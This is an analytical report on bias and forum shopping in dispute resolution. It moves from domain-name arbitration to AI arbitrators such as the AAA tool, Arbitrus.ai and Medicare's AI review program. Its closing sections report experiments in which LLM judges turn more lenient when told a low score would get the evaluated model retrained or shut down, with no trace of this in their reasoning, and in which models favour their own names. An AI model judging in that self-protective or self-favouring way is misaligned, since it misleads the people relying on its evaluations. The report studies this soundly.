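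Geist (2002), in *Domain Dispute Bias Goes From Bad to Worse*, answered by separating defaults from contested cases in a larger set of 4,332 decisions. Kesan and Gallo (2003), in *ICANN/UDRP Performance*, offered another explanation, that complainants chose providers mainly for their speed. The table combines Geist's win rates with Kesan and Gallo's estimates of median case duration.

| Provider | Complainants' win rate, defaults | Complainants' win rate, contested | Days, defaults | Days, contested |
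|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 92% | 70% | 48 | 53 |
| National Arbitration Forum | 98% | 69% | 33 | 37 |
| eResolution | 79% | 50% | 40 | 45 |

Even in contested cases, complainants won about 20 percentage points less often at eResolution than at its two larger rivals, so the objection that Geist had merely counted defaults was wrong. The comparison is still imperfect, because complainants chose where to file and may have sent different kinds of cases to each provider.

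Speed also can't fully explain where complainants filed. It could explain why the National Arbitration Forum was popular, since it was the fastest of the three and cheaper than WIPO. But WIPO received the most cases despite being the slowest, while eResolution was faster than WIPO and left the business. WIPO's reputation may have helped it, since it was a UN agency that had contributed the draft of the policy. The early figures suggest that complainants cared about winning, but they don't show how much.

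Geist's comparison of panel sizes is less convincing. Complainants won 68% of contested cases with one panelist and 46% of those with three. *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis et al., 2026) points out that a case gets three panelists only when a party asks for them. Registrants tend to ask when they have a workable defense, and complainants when they expect a close decision. Some of the 22-point gap therefore comes from differences in the cases, not the panelists.

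Providers may also have an innocent reason to rely on a few panelists. Kesan and Gallo argued that the busiest panelists made the system more efficient, though they also noticed that these panelists leaned toward complainants. Cases stayed concentrated among a few panelists for years. According to Geist (2010), in *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation*, Zak Muscovitch later found that one panelist had handled nearly a tenth of the Forum's almost 10,000 cases.

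### Do complainants still shop for a provider?

Adjibi and colleagues analyzed 90,153 decisions in English from 1999 to 2024. They looked at the law firms and other representatives that file cases for trademark holders, because recent studies comparing providers' market shares with their win rates had been inconclusive. These representatives appear in far more disputes than most of their clients, and the busiest had handled 2,631.

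Of the firms that filed with several providers, 291 kept alternating between them. Adjibi and colleagues modeled each firm's choices using the parties' locations, the provider's speed, the firm's recent win rate there and other factors. For 169 of the firms, the estimated chance of choosing a provider rose with past success there. Another 62 firms switched providers for good immediately after a loss. Together these firms filed 26,977 cases, about 30% of the total.

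That figure is best read as an upper limit on how often these firms shopped for a favorable provider, because it includes every dispute the 169 firms filed, even those in which they chose a provider for its speed or location. The average correlation between past success with a provider and choosing that provider was also modest, at 0.35. A firm might win more often at one provider because it sends its strongest cases there.

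Complainants now win more than 70% of contested single-panelist cases at four of the five current providers. Providers that compete for the same complainants could all have come to favor them, so similar win rates don't rule out bias. Complainants won less often at eResolution, but it has since left and no longer provides a comparison.

### The National Arbitration Forum

The National Arbitration Forum also ran a much larger business arbitrating consumer debt disputes. Credit card companies named it in their contracts and then brought claims there against customers who had not paid.

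In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the Forum for misleading consumers about its independence. The complaint alleged that an investment group called Accretive had a financial stake in both the Forum and a large debt-collection business. It also alleged that the Forum privately encouraged lenders to name it in their contracts. Within days the Forum settled, agreeing to stop taking new consumer arbitrations. It admitted no wrongdoing, and no court tried the allegations. The Forum kept its domain-name business and is still one of the five approved providers.

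The consumer group Public Citizen reported in 2007 that businesses had won 94% of about 19,000 Forum decisions in California. Businesses could win most debt cases even without bias, because many people do not respond to the claims and many of them do owe the money. Geist found that complainants also won 94% of domain cases in which the registrant did not respond. The California figure would be strong evidence of bias only if the Forum's arbitrators had ruled for businesses more often than courts did in comparable debt cases.

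Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor who worked as an arbitrator for the Forum, ruled for a credit card company in a series of cases and then awarded one of its customers about $48,000. Afterward, she said, the company had her removed from its other cases. Her account shows how a company with many cases could use the result of one to change who decided the others, while the customers in those cases had no reason to know that a more sympathetic arbitrator had left. One arbitrator's account cannot establish how often this happened.

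### Choosing judges or changing them?

Bartholet's removal was a selection effect because the company replaced her and she did not change how she ruled. Her colleagues might have become more cautious if they heard about it, which would be a behavior effect, but her account gives no evidence that they did. The alleged financial ties would have given the Forum a motive to favor collectors through either effect.

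The domain-name evidence also mostly concerns selection. Complainants favored the providers where they won most, and at least one of those providers gave most of its cases to a handful of panelists. A good test for a behavior effect would compare how the same panelist ruled when working for different providers. Kesan and Gallo made a similar comparison for four panelists, but they measured speed rather than verdicts. All four finished cases faster at the National Arbitration Forum than at WIPO, so the provider did affect how they worked.

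Adjibi and colleagues looked for another sign of changed behavior: panelists whose law firms later gained business from the complainants. Among the panelists they checked by hand, they found only nine disputes in which the panelist's firm went on to represent the same complainant, an average of three years later.

The evidence for selection is much stronger than the evidence for behavior. The strongest comes from securities arbitration, where firms ended up with arbitrators who favored them even though the lists were random. The behavior effect could be almost as large, at 3.5 points compared with 4.5 for selection, but that estimate depends on a model and on one change in the rules.

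## Where do AI systems already decide disputes, and who picks them?

In late 2026, few AI systems decide disputes without a human signing the result. The best-documented uses of AI in disputes are two arbitration services and a US government program that reviews medical claims. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator drafts an award for a human arbitrator to finish. Arbitrus.ai, a startup's product, issues the decision itself. In Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments, and they earn money when they refuse.

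| System | Who picks it | Who pays | Does a human sign? | Are outcomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA AI Arbitrator | Both parties, by agreement | The claimant, $2,500 | Yes | No |
| Arbitrus.ai | The parties, by agreement | Flat fee of $10,000 | No | Unclear |
| Medicare's WISeR program | Medicare picks the companies that do the reviews | Medicare, out of the savings | A clinician must review every refusal | In part, after a lawsuit |

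It is harder to document companies using AI judges for disputes with their own customers. The AI verdicts on Lemon's disputes were only an experiment, and Visa's tools do not decide disputes.

### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The AAA announced the service in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) and has since opened it to other commercial disputes. It takes only cases with two parties and no live hearing. According to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and had experts refine it. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case runs as follows:

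1. The claimant files a short description of the dispute online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
2. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the AI process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case moves to ordinary AAA arbitration if the parties' contract provides for that.
3. The two sides take turns submitting arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each turn.
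4. The software summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities. The parties check the summaries and comment on them.
5. The software analyzes the key issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The parties see the summaries but never the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they cannot tell how much the human arbitrator changed. Outsiders cannot tell either, because the AAA keeps cases confidential. If human arbitrators sign nearly every draft unchanged, the software is in effect deciding the cases. The AAA's own descriptions of the tool differ in emphasis. Its website says the tool does not decide cases, while its rules have both parties consent to the tool making "a preliminary decision".

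Neither party chooses the human arbitrator, because the software picks one from the roster of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). This removes the lists and rankings that brokerage firms used to their advantage. A party can still object that an arbitrator is biased, lacks independence or is not diligent, and the rules then provide for a replacement. They do not limit the number of objections. The AAA lists 17 people on the tool's panel, few enough for a company with many cases to learn how each one rules. A one-time opponent could not learn this from past awards, because they are confidential. The AAA might well reject objections made in bad faith.

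The rules also don't fix which version of the AI Arbitrator decides a case, although the version of the rules in force at filing governs the whole case. The software had reached release 1.6 by December 2026. The Lemon experiment showed that a new version of a model can decide the same cases differently.

The AAA has lowered its claims about speed. In February 2026 it told Bloomberg Government that the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40% to 50%. That must have been a projection, because Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not yet produced an award as of March. The AAA now cites "early results" showing cases resolved 20–25% faster, with savings of 35% or more, but does not say how many cases these results cover.

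For now, either side can decline the AI process after a dispute has arisen. In December 2026 the AAA offered the tool only for construction and commercial cases, but it expects to expand to consumer and employment cases. The right to refuse would matter more there than it does between two construction firms, because it would protect employees, and customers who had accepted a company's standard terms, from a judge the company had chosen in advance.

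In March 2026 the AAA also began offering its Resolution Simulator, which it describes as a tool that one party can use alone to get a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The result is not binding and is meant for planning and settlement talks. Both sides can use the tool, but a company that expects fifty similar disputes has more reason to try several versions of an argument and keep the most successful. It could do this before filing anything, although the simulation leaves out the other side's submissions and the human arbitrator's changes.

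### Arbitrus.ai

The startup Fortuna Arbitration launched Arbitrus.ai in February 2025 and, according to LawNext (2025), claims the system can fully replace human arbitrators and decide disputes within 72 hours. Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise* gives the price as a flat $10,000; the developers put the average cost of resolving a dispute at $100,000. Either party can start a case. As Legaltech Hub describes the process, the parties submit briefs and upload evidence, which can include video testimony. The system can ask for more information, and the parties can cross-examine witnesses if necessary. The system then issues a binding decision. The whole process can take as little as seven days.

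It is unclear whether a court would enforce such a decision. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement under US law is questionable if no human signs off on the award. French law allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

Fortuna is in a similar position to the organizations that compete for domain-name disputes, since it gets cases only if the people who write contracts choose it. A provider of human arbitrators that wanted to please those people would have to change whom it appointed, whereas Fortuna could alter the outcome of every later case by revising one system. There is no evidence that it has done so. Its price makes it an unlikely forum for small consumer claims unless the company pays the fee.

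### Medicare pays its reviewers for refusals

Arbitrators usually earn the same fee whichever side wins. Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction program, or WISeR, ties pay directly to the outcome.

Traditional Medicare has seldom required doctors to get permission before treating a patient. Since January 1, 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed it for certain services that Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor who skips this step faces a review before Medicare pays. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose six technology companies to do the reviews, according to DLA Piper (2026). CMS invited the companies to use AI, but a human clinician makes the final decision on any refusal.

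A company's pay depends on the requests and claims that Medicare does not end up paying. According to the National Law Review, CMS estimates the savings from requests made in advance by multiplying the number of unpaid requests by the average past payment for that service in the region. For claims reviewed after treatment, CMS starts with what Medicare would have paid for the refused services, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

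A simplified calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Let V be the price of the service, s the share of the savings that the company keeps, p the chance that the patient appeals and wins, and c the cost of the clinician's review. The company's expected gain from refusing rather than approving is

sV(1 − p) − c.

If s is 10%, p is 5% and c is $40, refusing a $1,000 procedure earns the company $55 on average, while refusing a $300 one loses it $11.50. In this calculation, a successful appeal takes back the payment but adds no penalty, so appeals deter refusals only if patients often appeal and win. The accuracy adjustment weakens the incentive to refuse, because mistakes in some cases can reduce the company's pay for others. These numbers are invented, but the formula gives a way to test whether pay influences the reviews. If it does, companies should refuse expensive services more often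 than cheap ones when the medical grounds are equally doubtful.

The outcomes so far are troubling, but they don't settle whether pay affects verdicts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the program's records. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages showing widespread delays and refusals, along with reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, puts the number of refusals revealed at 5,944 and reports an 83-day wait. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, had already reported complaints from doctors and patients about errors and red tape. CMS also had concerns within weeks of the launch. According to Hanson, it wrote to four of the six companies between January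 and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and refusal patterns it questioned.

A count of refusals shows little without the number of requests and an independent judgment of how many deserved approval. Delays may also have come from a rushed start. The best statistical evidence concerns how much care patients received. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett of the program's first six months. Relative to other states, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% in the six pilot states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the program did not change significantly. Because the data included patients who were not on Medicare, the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

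Medicare set up the program to reduce these services, which generally offer patients little benefit. The fall could therefore reflect sound refusals, wrongful refusals or doctors who stopped asking. To show that the payment rule biased the reviews, researchers would need to compare these decisions with those made on similar requests by reviewers who earned a flat fee.

If such a bias exists, the company could have introduced it by choosing a stricter model, setting a lower threshold for flagging requests, or giving its clinicians less time to overrule the software. The software would not need any information about how the company makes money. CMS is not neutral either, since it hired the companies to reduce spending. Patients rely on the review to be fair but choose neither the company nor the model.

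### How much can a court review?

Patients in WISeR can appeal a refusal. Someone who loses in arbitration has far fewer options. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 law that governs most private arbitration in the United States, lets a court cancel an award on four grounds:

- a party obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
- there was "evident partiality or corruption" among the arbitrators;
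- the arbitrators were guilty of misconduct, such as refusing to hear important evidence;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no definite award.

A mistake about the facts or the law is generally not enough to cancel an arbitrator's award. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that an invented citation alone would justify canceling an award.

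Evident partiality is the ground for canceling an arbitration award that is closest to capture. In *Commonwealth Coatings* (1968), the Supreme Court canceled an award because an arbitrator had not disclosed that one of the parties had been his paying client. Lower courts still disagree about how much proof to require. Some accept a reasonable impression of partiality, while others ask whether a reasonable person would have to conclude that the arbitrator was partial.

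Both tests suit a tie between one arbitrator and one party. A customer who lost to a company that had chosen a favorable AI model could show no such tie, and some argue that a machine cannot be partial at all. The model's bias would be visible only across many cases, which the customer could not see if they were confidential. The AAA's rules require the human arbitrator to disclose past dealings with the parties but require no similar disclosure about the AI Arbitrator.

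*LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first US case to raise an arbitrator's use of AI, ended without a ruling on the issue. The plaintiff asked a federal court in California to cancel an award in a dispute with the video game company Valve, accusing an AAA arbitrator of combining claims without consent and using ChatGPT to decide the case. In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, because it raised no question of federal law and did not meet the $75,000 minimum for disputes between citizens of different states. Most consumer disputes also fall below that minimum, so state courts are the more likely place to challenge an AI judge. The California Senate has passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

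According to Mayer Brown, the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) is the first publicly reported decision to annul an arbitration award because of AI-generated reasoning. A care provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. The arbitrator, whom the parties had chosen jointly from an agreed list, dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline. Gowling WLG reports that his analysis cited five sources that did not exist: three court decisions, an academic article and an arbitration award. It also cited a real decision that did not support his point.

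The arbitrator said afterward that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. The court concluded that he had delegated part of his decision. It reasoned that parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and judgment and are entitled to reasons that person wrote. Delegating the writing also breached the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret. The court did not ban AI, and it would let an award stand if the AI's part was minor or could not have affected the result. It ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days.

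The court did not find that the AI tool had favored the health authority. It also considered the 90-day deadline valid, so a new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again. The ruling protects parties who chose a human and got undisclosed AI reasoning instead. It would help less if the contract had named an AI judge, because the parties would have received the judge they agreed to. The invented citations also made the problem easy to prove. An award that favored one side but cited real cases would lack such obvious evidence.

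## Can a machine with no career to protect be captured?

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), the creators of Arbitrus.ai, argue in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* that an AI judge should be harder to capture than a human one. They describe a human arbitrator who knows that if "Acme Co." keeps losing, it will probably look for another arbitrator. Nobody else can tell whether knowing this influenced a ruling. Software has no income to protect and cannot own shares in a company that appears before it, so they conclude that it "physically cannot be partial".

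They accept that someone could program the system to rule for the company every time, but say that person would have to write the instruction down, and an investigator could find it. Their example is FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, where a line of code generated the size of a supposed insurance fund by multiplying trading volume by a random number. They also argue that a human judge who talks privately with one side might hint at the ruling or strike a deal, but a robot judge would not.

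The argument has some force. Egan and colleagues estimated that brokerage arbitrators lower their awards by 3.5 percentage points of the amount requested in order to be chosen, and a program that earns nothing has no such incentive.

Gandall and McLaren are chief executive and chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, which sells Arbitrus. They tested the system on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. Those results don't show whether it favors one side. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues concede that the question about incentives applies "more realistically" to arbitration companies than to individual arbitrators. They answer that Arbitrus has to follow the rules in its code, whereas a human arbitrator can break the rules of the American Arbitration Association. That addresses the risk of an arbitrator disobeying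 the rules, but a vendor could still rewrite them to keep its customers.

If courts agreed that a machine cannot be partial, people who lost an arbitration decided by one might be worse off. Evans argues in *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026) that the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for canceling an award assume a human arbitrator. If "partiality" cannot apply to software, a court has almost nothing to review. Evans concludes that courts cannot enforce purely AI-generated awards under the act as it stands. Gandall and colleagues want courts to enforce such awards, but also want the law changed so that courts can better examine the code.

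### Choosing a judge that already leans your way

A company can get favorable rulings from judges that have no wish to please it, as long as the judges rule differently and the company can choose among them. Brokerage firms gained more from striking generous arbitrators from the list than from the arbitrators' own efforts to be chosen. Using software as the judge removes only the advantage that came from those efforts.

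A company's choice of judge also doesn't show up in the judge's code. Every customer gets the same model, and it may rule for companies because of a defensible view about the burden of proof, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the Lemon disputes. The evidence would be in the company's records of which models it tried, if it kept any. Even a deliberate bias could be hard to find in a language model, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers that developers set through training, not on a readable line such as "company always wins".

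Contract law may help customers more than the rules on partiality. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, notes that judges readily refuse to enforce clauses that let one party alone pick the arbitrator. A customer could argue that a clause naming the company's preferred model does exactly that. Horton thinks AI rulings fall outside the Federal Arbitration Act, which would leave each state free to decide whether to allow them.

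Financial economists have studied a similar problem with credit ratings. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models sellers of securities who can get ratings from several agencies and publish only the most favorable. Each agency's estimate is honest and right on average but contains some error. The published ratings still end up too high.

Suppose an asset deserves a score of 70, and each agency is equally likely to give it 65 or 75. A single agency's rating averages 70. With two agencies, the seller can publish the higher rating, which is 75 unless both gave 65, so the published rating averages 72.5. With five agencies it averages 74.7. No agency favored the seller, but buyers who take the published rating at face value will pay too much.

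In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, sellers have little reason to shop around for ratings when assets are simple, because the agencies agree. They gain a reason when assets are complex enough for ratings to differ, and competition among more agencies makes ratings inflation worse. By analogy, the choice of AI judge should matter little in a case about an unpaid invoice that nobody contests, and more when the evidence is thin or the contract is ambiguous.

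The analogy is imperfect because the sellers choose after seeing the ratings, so they benefit from random error. A company that names a model in its contract chooses before the disputes arise, and a model that happened to favor the company in testing may not do so again. The company can therefore benefit only from lasting differences in the models' average leanings.

### What is the best of five worth?

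Suppose a company can choose among five AI judges. On the same cases, the rates at which they rule for the company have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the rates are normally distributed, the highest of the five will average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A company that knew the true rates could gain about 1.16 × 5 = 5.8 points over a randomly drawn judge.

In practice the company has to estimate the rates, perhaps by running each model on old disputes. If it usually wins about 90% of cases, a test on 100 cases has a sampling error of about 3 points. It will sometimes pick a model that was merely lucky. Its expected gain is

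m × σ² ⁄ √(σ² + s²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates, s is the sampling error, and m is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. With five judges, this gives 1.16 × 25 ⁄ √34, or about 5.0 points.

| Judges to choose from | Gain if the company knows the true rates | Gain after testing each on 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |
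| 3 | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 8.0 points |

The winning model's test score would exaggerate its lean. With five judges, the winner would score about 6.8 points above average in the test but only 5.0 afterward. The company would still be better off. Even with only 25 test cases per model and an error of 6 points, the expected gain would be 3.7 points.

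All of this depends on how much the judges differ. If the standard deviation were 1 point instead of 5, a company testing five models on 100 cases each would gain only about 0.4 points, and its choice would depend mostly on luck.

### Do AI judges differ enough?

Some evidence suggests that a company would gain little by choosing among AI judges, because they agree so closely. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and AI models' answers to legal questions and found far less variation among the models. On a question about a landlord's notice, most models gave the same number, 24. But models that agree on a reasonable notice period may still disagree about who should win a disputed card charge. The models also gave a few extreme answers, and a company shopping for a judge would look for the model most likely to give them.

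*Silicon Formalism* (2026) found a much sharper disagreement. It tested models on an invented legal dispute about an accident, designed so that the correct outcome was known in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5 always followed the law. The older GPT-4.1 always followed it when it was a flexible standard, but never when it was a fixed rule. GPT-4.1 may have applied the law of the place where both parties lived every time, which would explain this result. A party who would benefit from that law could have gained a great deal by choosing the older model. As models get better at applying clear rules, they may come to disagree only on questions that have no settled answer.

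The largest study of how AI judges differ in strictness looked at essays rather than disputes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Adjusted for the spread of scores, the models' strictness varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of trained human raters.

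Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56. A school could therefore pick a lenient grader and truthfully say that it agreed with humans about as well as the others. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested also shifted the scores, by up to 133 points.

Finding out which way a judge leans may take little work. Sunkavalli recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays to detect changes in a grader, and 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts. A deployer could use the same method to compare graders and choose a favorable one, but it would have to test them with its own instructions, because rewording the English rubric changed which models were strictest.

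A strict grader lowers everyone's score, so strictness matters most when there is a pass mark and less for rankings. Sunkavalli found no case in which adjusting for strictness reliably reversed the order of two models. Disputes between a company and its customers are more like tests with a pass mark. In the Lemon cases, the customer always made the claim, so a stricter standard of proof nearly always helped the company.

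The Kleros experiment that Wolters Kluwer published is still the most direct evidence about disputes. In it, Lemon's win rates under ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 have a standard deviation of about 6 points. This is close to the 5 points assumed above, though three models are too few for a good estimate.

The two versions of Claude gave different verdicts in 11 cases, and the newer version favored Lemon in ten of them. A two-sided sign test, which counts equally lopsided splits in either direction, gives that result a p-value of about 0.01. The gap between ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 is about as convincing, with a p-value between 0.001 and 0.013, depending on how many of ChatGPT's three customer wins were also among Claude's 14.

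The sample is small, however. The company's win rate rose by 9 points between the two versions of Claude, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 15. The test also assumes that the disputes are independent, but they all came from one company. Opus 4.8 read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favor, although courts usually read them against whoever wrote the contract. One ambiguous term could have changed several verdicts, which would make the p-value too low. A team without Kleros's stake in the result would need to repeat the experiment with several companies before anyone relied on the size of the effect.

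### Lasting lean or random noise?

Two models may give different verdicts because they have different leanings or because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured both effects by having AI judges referee 378 player actions from nine games in a crisis exercise. A player proposes an action and states its chance of success, the judge sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only the judge. In one example, a roll of 10 succeeded under the rulebook but failed when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set a higher target.

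The table gives the share of outcomes that changed when the same model judged the actions again and when Epstein switched between models from two developers.

| Change | Judge sets the target freely | Judge adjusts the rulebook's target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, run again | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, run again | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Switch between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.5% | 7.7% |

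When the judge could decide freely, rerunning the same model changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another developer's model. Even two judges with identical leanings would disagree about as often as repeated runs of either one. After subtracting that noise, Epstein found that switching models changed only about 3% more of the outcomes under either method, and nine games were too few to be sure of even that difference. The reruns also came six weeks after the first runs, so some of the apparent noise could come from changes to the models.

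These results suggest that not every changed verdict is evidence of a lean. The Kleros article reports no second run of the same model, so noise may explain some of its 11 changed verdicts, but noise does not easily explain why ten of them went the same way.

For a company choosing a judge, the overall win rate matters more than the number of changed verdicts. When free to decide, Opus 5 let 287 of the 378 actions succeed and Gemini 251, a gap of 9.5 percentage points. Epstein stresses how similar the judges' overall success rates were. A gap of that size may be tolerable in a crisis exercise, but it would be valuable to a company with thousands of disputes. The true gap is uncertain because the nine games reuse many of the same actions. The exercise also included no judge deployed by a party with a stake in the result.

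The gap also reversed when the judges had to start from the rulebook's target. Gemini then let 279 actions succeed and Opus 265. If judges in real disputes behave like this, whether a judge favors companies may depend on the combination of model and procedure rather than on the model alone. That would make shopping harder to detect and give the deployer more judges to choose from. Five models with four sets of instructions make 20 possible judges, but if the combinations have similar leanings, the deployer would gain less than the table shows for 20 independent judges.

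Random noise can also help a company if it is the only party that can ask for a second ruling. As in the credit-rating problem, the company can use the more favorable of two opinions, though here both come from the same honest judge. Opus 5 changed 15.9% of outcomes when it had discretion, and on average about half of such changes should turn a loss into a win. If a judge in real disputes were equally inconsistent, a company that could rerun every case it lost and keep any win would raise its win rate by about 8 percentage points without changing models. With the more consistent procedure, the gain would be about 1.5 points.

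### Learning how the judge rules

Horton is concerned that AI arbitration will have its own format and quirks, and that the companies that use it most will learn what works, even if nobody can choose the judge. Evidence from human arbitration gives this idea limited support, since Chandrasekher and Horton found that companies did not win more often as they gained experience. But a company can practice in private with a tool such as the AAA's Resolution Simulator, which it could never do with a human arbitrator.

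Gandall and colleagues hope a later version of Arbitrus will make learning easier still by letting a party find out in advance how it would rule on something the party is considering. To avoid secret contact with one side, they suggest notifying the contract's other signatories whenever one party gets such an answer. Each customer would then hear about one question, while a company with thousands of similar contracts could collect all the answers.

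## Do AI judges change their verdicts when they know whose interests are at stake?

A behavior effect occurs only if an AI judge rules differently depending on whom it serves. If many customers share one model, information about the deployer can reach the model only through its input text, such as its instructions or the case file.

No published study appears to have tested this directly by changing who deploys an AI judge while keeping the cases the same. In the closest experiments, researchers told judges how their verdicts would affect the model being evaluated, told models which company had made them, or had a client press a model for a lower audit estimate. Some found clear shifts and others found none.

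### When a low score has consequences

Gupta and colleagues, in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges are more lenient toward a model when a low score would harm it. They collected 1,520 answers to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general quality benchmark, MT-Bench. Some answers were safe, some were refusals and some were openly harmful. Others were subtly flawed, such as an explanation of household chemistry that described how to produce toxic gas but left out the safety warnings. Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 served as judges and labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

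Each judge evaluated the same answers under four sets of instructions. The baseline said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. The other three each added a notice that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently taken out of service, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. This produced 18,240 judgments. A judge that considered only the answers should have given the same verdicts under all four sets, apart from random variation.

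The headline result came from the R1 judge, which labeled 33.1% of the subtly flawed answers on HarmBench unsafe under the baseline and 23.3% under the notice about millions of users, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. Most shifts were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points toward leniency, depending on the judge and the notice, but their detailed results, averaged across the two safety benchmarks, show shifts of only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

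Their main statistical test counts how many results went in each direction. Each combination of judge, safety benchmark, answer type and notice gives one result, for a total of 72. They report that 58 of these were lenient or unchanged, which would happen less than once in 1,000 tries if each result were a coin toss. But an unchanged result is not evidence of leniency, and the detailed results contain 56 such cases, not 58:

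| Benchmark | More lenient | Unchanged | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| Both | 46 | 10 | 16 |

Chance is still an unlikely explanation when the ten unchanged results are left out. Lenient results then make up 46 of 62, and coin tosses would produce at least that many less than once in 1,000 tries. Even if all ten count against leniency, the probability of getting at least 46 of 72 by chance is about 0.01.

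More seriously, the 72 results are not independent. The three notices share a baseline, so a judge that happened to be strict in the baseline run would appear more lenient under all three. Also, almost all the evidence comes from HarmBench. On WildGuard, the split of 16 to 13 is close to what chance would produce. On MT-Bench, which the count leaves out, the notices made Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 more lenient toward flawed answers but stricter toward refusals.

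Gupta and colleagues expected the notice about millions of users to make the judges stricter, but overall it made them more lenient, as the two threats did. They suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. Another possibility is that the judges favored the model under evaluation. Leniency would spare that model from retraining or removal and give it a wider release.

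It is also possible that any added paragraph would have changed the verdicts. Each notice began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and the experiment did not test an irrelevant notice of similar length, so it is hard to attribute the shift to the consequences themselves.

The R1 judge writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for words about consequences and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that someone reading the reasoning would not notice the bias. They may be right, but the result needs checking because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which should have appeared a few times by chance in thousands of passages about harmful requests.

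The notices to the judge described what was at stake for the model under evaluation but did not mention who had chosen the judge. The closest real case is a developer that grades its own model, because a high score would benefit both. Even for that case the evidence is limited, because all three judges were open models and none was a leading commercial system.

### Telling a model who it is

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed which model the judge identified itself as, a factor closer to the judge's own interests. They first gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own names with the pleasant words, and their rivals' names with the unpleasant ones, 87%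 to 98% of the time.

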